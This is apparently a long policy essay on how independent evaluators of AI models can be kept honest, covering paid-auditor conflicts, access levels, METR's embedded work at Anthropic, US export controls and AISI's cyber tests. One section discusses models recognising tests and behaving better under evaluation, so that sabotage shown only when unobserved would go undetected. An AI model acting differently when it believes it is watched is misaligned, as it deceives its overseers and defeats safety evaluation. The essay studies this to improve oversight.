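Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid rating agencies to say how safe those securities were. The agencies gave many of them the top grade, AAA. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

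Falling house prices and bad models explain part of this failure, but Duflo and colleagues also cite studies that point to the incentive. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Another compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors, and found that the ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond market, as pass rates did in New York.

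Like frontier evaluators, rating agencies have a few large clients who bring repeat business. Investors could check the agencies' ratings of ordinary bonds against a long record of defaults, but that record did not prevent the agencies from misjudging complicated new products. Frontier evaluators have no such record for the catastrophic risks they study, and the systems they evaluate are always new.

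The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants.

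PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, which can explain the failure without assuming that the certifier was protecting its fees. But TÜV Rheinland had little reason to look harder, and the rules didn't clearly require it to. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. EU law now requires surprise audits of manufacturers like PIP at least once every five years.

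This case probably applies to AI more directly than the others. The triage assistant would go through the same European system of notified bodies, and an auditor who checks only procedures could miss a fault in the product, as TÜV Rheinland did. A developer that knows the date of a test could also give the auditor a more careful version of the model than its customers use. Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts would catch this substitution cheaply.

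### Disclosure, cooling-off and an auditor of auditors

The mildest remedies let the developer keep choosing and paying its assessor. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose financial relationships, contracts to follow standard terms, and staff to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. Desai adds that assessors should disclose commercial ties before the work begins. California's new laws contain weak versions of some of these rules.

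Disclosure is easy, and an insurer could use it to give less weight to a report from a firm that earns half its income from one developer. But a hospital that can't judge a certificate may not learn much from a list of interests. Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also make evaluation firms less attractive to work for, since an engineer who would have to wait a year before joining a lab may go straight to the lab. Under either rule, the developer still pays the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors worked under certification and a three-year limit, and they still misreported nearly a third of readings.

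Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the US set up after Enron, which decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine those auditors. Such a body raises both p and L but doesn't change V. Three former heads of the American securities regulator had supported making companies change auditors regularly, which would have reduced V, but Congress didn't require it. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

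Some auditors would welcome tougher rules. One argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious failures, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. As AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains, the attraction is that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do, and competition pushes them to keep their methods up to date.

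American politicians have taken up several versions of this idea. Connecticut's 2026 law creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation, favours voluntary certification under government oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

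The evidence from New York is a serious objection. If developers can choose among five verifiers, each verifier has a reason to be the most lenient. Hadfield's answer is that the government can withdraw a verifier's licence if its clients fail to meet the required outcomes. This could work for triage assistants, because hospitals see thousands of patients and can count missed heart attacks. It works much less well for rare disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Lax and strict verifiers would have identical records until the first disaster, so the government would have to judge their methods, which the proposal assumes governments do badly.

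A firm minimum standard would limit the damage from developers paying their own verifiers, because verifiers would have less room to compete on leniency. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* praises the bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan because the government, not the company, would set the acceptable level of risk. But according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

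### A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a system closer to Gujarat's, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect a fee from AI companies and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning auditors to audits. If the clearinghouse gave each of ten evaluators an equal chance of every job, an evaluator would have a 10% chance of working for the same developer next year, whether its report was lenient or harsh.

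Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. In a hypothetical example, a 0.1% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million, enough for 66 evaluations at $1.5 million each.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the fee that developers pay to the clearinghouse to be opt-in. A developer that disliked its auditors could stop paying, and if five developers contributed equally, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income. The pressure to be lenient would move from the individual evaluator to the clearinghouse. A compulsory levy would solve this problem but would need a stronger law.

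Random assignment also wastes expertise, since it could send a specialist in biological risks to audit a company's computer security. The clearinghouse could assign auditors at random within each speciality, but some specialities have only one or two good teams. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so a federal clearinghouse might also be vulnerable to political pressure.

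Foreign evaluators' access to work would depend on whom the clearinghouse accredited. An accredited laboratory in Singapore would no longer need connections in San Francisco to get work. But if the clearinghouse accepted only American firms, it could close much of the frontier market to everyone else.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers with their own money at stake judge the risks. Developers could still shop around for a generous insurer, but an insurer that kept underestimating risks would go out of business.

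An insurer can lose only what it has, so it has little reason to pay for a careful study of the worst disasters. If an insurer with €5 billion of capital covered a developer that caused €100 billion of damage, it would bear at most 5% of the cost. Trout (2024) therefore proposes a mandatory scheme in which a government agency plays a central part. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, priced by risk and based mainly on the effective computing power used. This is easy to administer, but a fee that depends only on computing power doesn't reward a developer for being careful.

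Insurers may also be poor inspectors. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. In a blog post from the Institute for Law and AI, an employee of the AI insurance company AIUC asks whether insurers will reduce harm or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their clients from liability, either of which saves the insurer money.

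The precedent from cyber insurance is discouraging, but it comes from a largely voluntary market. A law could require insurers to obtain an independent assessment before selling a policy. Insurance looks like one of the better remedies for ordinary products such as triage assistants, where claims will be frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

### Taking no money from developers

An evaluator can refuse developers' money, as METR does. This removes fees as a source of pressure, but METR still needs access to models, and a developer can withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors may avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise future access. Media attention adds to the pressure, because a developer embarrassed in the press may cooperate less with the evaluator next time.

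Donors also have interests. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe may prefer to fund an evaluator that finds alarming results, which could bias the evaluator toward overstating risks rather than understating them.

Most evaluators couldn't follow METR's example. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes current funding for independent assessors as brittle, with many small organisations vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. An exporting country has a more basic problem, because evaluators that refuse to charge developers bring in no export income unless someone else abroad pays them.

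### Does distance make evaluators independent?

The British and Singaporean governments might hope to market their evaluators as neutral outsiders, with some justification. Engineers in London or Singapore are less likely to share flats, investors and former employers with the staff of a San Francisco lab, and Singapore's government has no frontier lab to protect. Britain's claim is weaker because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the government may want to keep those jobs there.

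But V doesn't depend on geography. A £2 million contract is worth as much in Singapore as in San Francisco, and perhaps more if Singapore offers fewer alternatives. The labs also recruit abroad, and foreign evaluators embedded at a lab spend their days with its staff just as local ones do. Distance can also lower p, because journalists and whistleblowers near the lab may know little about a foreign evaluator, and an American court may find it harder to obtain the evaluator's records.

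The government of a country that exports assurance services also has a conflict of interest once it has promised export growth. Ministers will be reluctant to strike off a leading exporter, particularly if its five clients account for much of the country's sales to frontier developers. The assurance regulator should therefore answer to no ministry, or at least not to the one that promotes the industry.

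### Strictness as a selling point

A country with strict rules for assessors may win or lose clients, depending on who chooses the assessor and whether anyone can tell a careful assessment from a careless one. If developers choose and their customers accept any certificate, the country loses business. A British rule can stop careless British auditors from undercutting careful ones, but it can't stop careless auditors abroad from doing so.

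Medical device certification in the EU is a cautionary example. A certificate from a notified body in one EU country is valid in all of them, so manufacturers can look for the most lenient one. In 2012, reporters for the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant modelled on one that had been withdrawn as unsafe, and a Czech notified body was prepared to approve it. Stricter certification in Germany or Britain would not have kept such an implant out of hospitals there.

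The result changes if insurers, regulators or large buyers reward strict certificates. Developers with good products then have a reason to choose the strict country, because passing there sets them apart, while developers with bad products stay away. The country would probably have fewer clients but could charge them more. This suits a small country better than a large one, since a small country needs only a small share of the world market.

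A government also has a reason to enforce strictness that a single firm lacks. If ten firms sell under the same national reputation, one of them can gain £2 million from a lenient report, but the other nine would also lose some clients in a scandal. The lenient firm ignores those losses when it compares V with pL.

Backchecks like Gujarat's may be a practical way to protect that reputation. If a government repeated a random 20% of its firms' assessments, and each repeat had an 80% chance of exposing a lenient report, the repeats alone would give a lenient report a 16% chance of being exposed (p). That would deter a firm with ten equal clients, whose threshold is at most 10%. It would not deter a firm with five clients that is sure to lose one by being honest, because its threshold is 20%. To deter that firm, the government would have to repeat more than a quarter of the assessments.

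Repeating 20% of assessments as a check would add about 10% to the cost of testing, if each repeat costs half as much as the original because the test already exists. British specialists sell perhaps £0.7 billion of assurance services a year. If half of that were testing, the checks would cost about £35 million a year. Exporters would struggle to pass on a 10% price increase to developers who don't value the checks, so the government would probably have to pay for them, at least until enough foreign buyers specifically asked for the checked certificate.

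## Access to models, and who can refuse it

A government that wants to repeat a fifth of its firms' tests needs access to the models, just as the firms do. The Dublin company can give a second laboratory a login for its triage assistant in an afternoon, but it can't let anyone inspect the underlying model, because it only rents it from the US lab. Frontier evaluators need the lab's permission for anything beyond what ordinary customers get, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could refuse access too.

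### What each kind of access shows

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous with a single success, such as a working cyberattack. Proving that it isn't capable is much harder. If 1,000 attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000) on the true success rate, with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to the evaluator's own way of prompting the model, and a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

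The model may also refuse. To find out whether a model can't write an attack or just won't, an outside evaluator needs a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test such versions because these tests show how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

Some developers also let evaluators see output probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. An evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who could only read answers would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

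Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. It also shows what a thief could turn a stolen model into. An evaluator with black-box access can only send queries. With white-box access, an evaluator can see the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and trace what happens inside the model as it answers. This makes attacks much more efficient, because the evaluator can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would weaken a safeguard.

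Training records help an evaluator find out whether the developer trained the model to pass the test. A model trained on thousands of similar questions may do well on the test and badly elsewhere. Records of computing use can also reveal a model that the developer has not disclosed.

An evaluator learns little about the company from any of this. A model can pass every test while managers overrule the safety team or leave the promised monitoring switched off. To find that out, an evaluator needs incident reports, records of decisions and conversations with staff. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. A lab runs many versions of its models at once, so an auditor might approve the public one and miss an internal version with fewer restrictions. An auditor might also approve the safeguards on the public service and miss that the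 model's weights are poorly secured. A thief can run stolen weights without any safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Transluce's finding of August 2026, that models adapt their behaviour to whoever they think is talking to them, is a good reason not to rely on queries alone. Suppose the triage assistant rates 3% of urgent cases as routine in real use, but only 1% when a case looks like a test. (Both figures are invented.) If it recognises 80% of the evaluator's cases as tests, the evaluator will measure

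0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

This is less than half the real rate, and running ten times as many cases would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number.

The small average effects that Transluce found are fairly reassuring about an assistant used by thousands of ordinary patients. They are less reassuring about rare behaviour such as sabotage, because a model that misbehaved only when nobody was testing it would look safe in tests.

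The earlier paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones are probably better at it.

Evaluators used to check a model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised a test, but newer models' reasoning often contains none. Evaluators with logs of real use can compare how the model behaves with customers and with testers. Those with access to the model's internals, which an ordinary customer account doesn't provide, can try to suppress that recognition. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed them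 and reran the tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often.

The Dublin company's evaluator can use a simpler remedy, which is to build the test from messages that real patients have already sent, once the patients have consented and someone has removed their names.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor sees more information and relies less on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

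| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and output probabilities; some documents and interviews | $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company tells it |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, past incidents, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
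| AAL-3 | Several years | Weights, training data, every system and decision | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Very little |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can catch obvious dangers and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but it will miss abilities that are hard to draw out and anything the company hides.

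At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and uses statistical patterns in the answers to check that customers are getting the same model that was tested. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a well-organised fraud.

An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for the work. AAL-4 is for companies that may cheat at every opportunity. Its auditors would take chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues compare this to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

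In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, and most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Practice has since advanced. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 was about as long as an AAL-2 audit and drew on roughly the same kinds of interviews and computing records. But METR was investigating how quickly AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, which is only part of what an AAL-2 audit would cover.

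Higher assurance levels are harder to deliver from abroad. An evaluator in London or Singapore can do most AAL-1 work over the internet, but AAL-2 requires confidential files and long conversations with the lab's staff, so the evaluator will probably have to send people to California.

### The terms developers set

Developers decide how much time evaluators get, which versions they see and what they may publish. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days and read its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and on trends from earlier models, and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The evaluation reaches AAL-1 at most by Brundage and colleagues'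 standards.

METR got much more access for its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the materials it received, including an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and details of a staff survey. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions were poorly framed. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can therefore still publish a harsh verdict, although METR didn't risk losing fees by doing so.

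Developers have good reasons for caution. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious users and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it has since spent more on security. An evaluator that works for several labs would be especially attractive to attackers, and the labs may worry that it will carry secrets from one to another.

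A government could pay for secure offices and staff vetting, which are expensive for a firm of twenty people. This would remove one of the better reasons for refusing a small foreign evaluator access to models.

Without an agreement with the developer, an evaluator has to work through an ordinary account, which the developer can close if the testing breaks its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "safe harbours", which would protect researchers from punishment if they test in good faith and follow accepted practice. Safe harbours wouldn't give evaluators access to anything the public can't already see.

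### What METR found at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

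METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

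Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report let METR correct a misleading impression left by the public one. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that second conclusion.

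Other people can't check most of this, however. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Financial auditors similarly warn readers that they couldn't check everything when a client withholds records. The warning is useful, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. The published benchmark estimates are too far apart to settle the matter, since 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration and 2.9 nearly a tripling.

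On 27 November, a committee of British MPs asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, though she accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, accepting that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material but arguing that this was no reason to withhold it from MPs who would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

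Byrne has the better argument because MPs don't build AI models, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish redacted reports if their boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators saw the full versions. The British committee can formally demand documents, but it has little power to punish a refusal, especially by a company whose records are in San Francisco.

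### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei presented this as the first step towards slowing AI development, because companies won't trust each other to slow down unless somebody can verify it.

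Anthropic immediately committed to giving embedded evaluators the same access as its own risk teams and letting them publish without its editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. It began with METR in October. A Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, puts the team at six people and adds that Anthropic supplied computers and office space and cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

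Anthropic can keep this promise and still redact heavily. METR draws its own conclusions but needs Anthropic's permission to cite confidential facts in support of them, so Anthropic could weaken a conclusion it disliked by removing the evidence. There is no sign that it did so with the November assessment, since it says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't be policing itself at all, and points out that the company proposing the rules is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei in effect replies that the companies shouldn't have the last word. He wanted governments to impose the same duty on other developers from the start, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. This answers Karpf's objection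 only if the law also settles who picks the evaluators, what a company may redact and who sees the unredacted version.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, but their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. He concluded in 2009 that its staff had deferred too much to the banks. Evaluators who share an office with a lab's engineers for a year could become too deferential as well. They would also be in a weaker position than bank supervisors, who have legal authority and whom a bank can't remove.

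The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, tries to limit such capture by ruling out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has similar criteria and doesn't want evaluators to hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These conditions address financial ties, but not friendships or an evaluator's fear of losing access. Regularly replacing part of the team might help with the friendships, but newcomers would need training.

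Embedding also makes it harder to protect a company's secrets while keeping auditors independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored company devices to prevent leaks, but they also want to stop the developer from watching the tests. A company that monitors an auditor's laptop can probably see what the auditor is looking for.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views, rival companies could copy what works, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. Cotra concedes that capacity and trade secrets will always limit how much can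 be published. For example, METR didn't publish its prompts or code after investigating the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

By that standard, the November assessment was disappointing, though disclosing the redaction was better than hiding it. Cotra's argument is also a problem for governments that hope to sell certificates for frontier models. If nobody yet knows what a safe developer would have to prove, evaluators are doing research, and customers usually pay less reliably for research than for certificates.

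### When a foreign government closes the door

An evaluator in London can lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, even if it has a willing client, secure offices and an excellent reputation. Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and knowledge to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from either lab.

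Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, the British government's testing institute. The White House planned for an American review to come first. One justification, quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), was "Because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

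No law obliged AISI's partners to obey this request. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. Anthropic had good reason to cooperate because it had lost its two best models to an export order in June.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without running afoul of the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Butcher called the reversal a big win for Britain (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models" before they are deployed (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

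The two newspaper reports were 17 days apart, though the interruption itself may have been longer, given Anthropic's earlier refusal. Even 17 days can disrupt an evaluation, because evaluators often work in short windows before a release. Suppose a lab releases a model every 60 days and gives an evaluator access for the 14 days before each release. A 17-day interruption that starts at a random time has a (17 + 14) ÷ 60, or about 52%, chance of overlapping the window and a (17 − 14) ÷ 60, or 5%, chance of covering all of it. An evaluator with five such clients on independent schedules has a 97% chance of losing time with at least one. Paying the six-person team in the earlier example contract while it was idle for 17 days would cost about $130,000, roughly half the profit.

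The damage to a firm's reputation could be worse. A lab with a launch date would rather hire an evaluator that can't lose access the week before. The firm could respond by opening an office in San Francisco and hiring Americans, but then the wages would go to workers outside Britain. Sending British staff instead may not secure access. Brundage and colleagues warn that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see, and American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the US.

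The request did concern a government institute, and Washington may object less to a British company seeing a model than to the British state seeing one. But AISI is probably the best-connected foreign evaluator in the world. A start-up in Singapore couldn't ask its prime minister to raise every access request with the president.

### Ways round dependence

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer's processor. The computer's owner can't read its contents, and the chip can produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The developer loads an encrypted model, the evaluator loads encrypted tests, and the enclave releases only the results that both have agreed on. This prevents the evaluator from copying the weights and the developer from training its next model on the test questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic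 and AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use as of January 2026.

If enclaves worked for large models, an evaluator in Singapore could examine a model's internals while the weights stayed in California. This would weaken the argument that foreign testers are a security risk, and it would make some AAL-2 and AAL-3 work exportable. But somebody at the lab would still have to load the model, so the lab or a government could still refuse access. Enclaves also can't replace interviews with staff.

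The law can make refusal expensive. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A developer will give access if

profit from the market > cost of giving access + any penalty at home

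The EU has about 450 million people, so a lab that left rather than grant access would lose a large market. A lab might well prefer to leave Singapore, which has about six million. Britain is in between. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether they were considering legal requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Smaller countries could improve their chances by demanding the same access together.

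Even the EU might not get access to a model if Washington forbade the lab to comply, because the penalty at home could exceed any European profit. Laws that depend on market access also give a country less leverage over models that a lab hasn't released or uses only internally, and unreleased models are the ones the White House wanted to keep from AISI.

A treaty could in principle guarantee access before release. The memorandum on testing advanced models that Britain and the US signed in April 2024 wasn't legally binding and didn't prevent the September request. A treaty would be harder to ignore, but it would take years to negotiate and a later president could withdraw from it.

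Britain has depended on American cooperation before. The two countries worked together on nuclear weapons during the Second World War, until an American law cut Britain off in 1946. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic bomb and tested a hydrogen bomb. American fears about Soviet progress played a part, but Britain had also become a more useful partner. The ability to find dangers that American testers miss would make an evaluator useful in a similar way, and it costs much less to develop than a bomb.

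Treaties might also create work for neutral countries. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may eventually be needed to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety. Rival governments are unlikely to open their labs to each other's inspectors, so independent auditors could act as go-betweens. Having no frontier lab would then be an advantage for Singapore or Switzerland. But no such agreement exists, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026, so it is too early for a country to build an industry on this work.

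Countries don't have to negotiate for access to open-weight models, such as Mistral Large 4 and its Chinese competitors. Anyone can download the weights, inspect them, fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards, and no government can take the copies back. If the Dublin company ran such a model on its own machines, it could give its evaluator white-box access without asking anybody. The model would also stay the same until the company chose to change it, so the evaluation would remain valid for longer.

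Evaluators in any country can use open-weight models to train staff and develop methods, but the best of these models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, so testing them doesn't show what the closed ones do. Weights also come without training records, incident reports or staff to interview, and a developer could decide to keep its next model closed. Because nobody needs the developer's permission to test an open model, the developer has less reason to pay for an evaluation. The customers would mostly be companies that use the model, as in application assurance.

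Testing finished applications avoids most of these problems. The Dublin company decides who may test its assistant, and a London evaluator can measure how often it misses heart attacks without needing US permission. The evaluator can't rule out a hidden flaw in the underlying model, or tell whether the US lab has had incidents it hasn't disclosed. Export controls also remain a risk. If the US government forced the lab to withdraw its model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, the assistant would stop working and the evaluation would be worthless. A careful hospital would therefore want the Dublin company to keep a second model ready, preferably from another country, and would need the assistant evaluated with that model too.

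## How state institutes shape the market

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models free of charge, though it lost early access to them for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. A London firm that hopes to sell similar tests to OpenAI is therefore competing with its own government. But the same firm may also write its tests with AISI's software, employ people AISI trained and have AISI as a customer.

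Economists say that a public body crowds out private firms when it takes work that customers would have paid them to do, and crowds them in when it brings them customers, skills or tools they would otherwise lack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is big enough to do a good deal of both. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, about a tenth of the £0.7 billion that Britain's specialised assurance firms probably make in sales. The October 2026 budget promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

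### Free tests

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. Designing, building and securing it took five months. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

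| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. Real attackers would face more obstacles. As *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

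At the median prices, the 23 successful runs come to about $6,700 in total. But if six people spent five months building the network, their time would cost about $1.2 million at the rate in the earlier example contract. A private evaluator would have to recover that money from clients, whereas AISI can give the results away.

Once a lab has a free test, it will pay for another only if

value of the additional findings > fee

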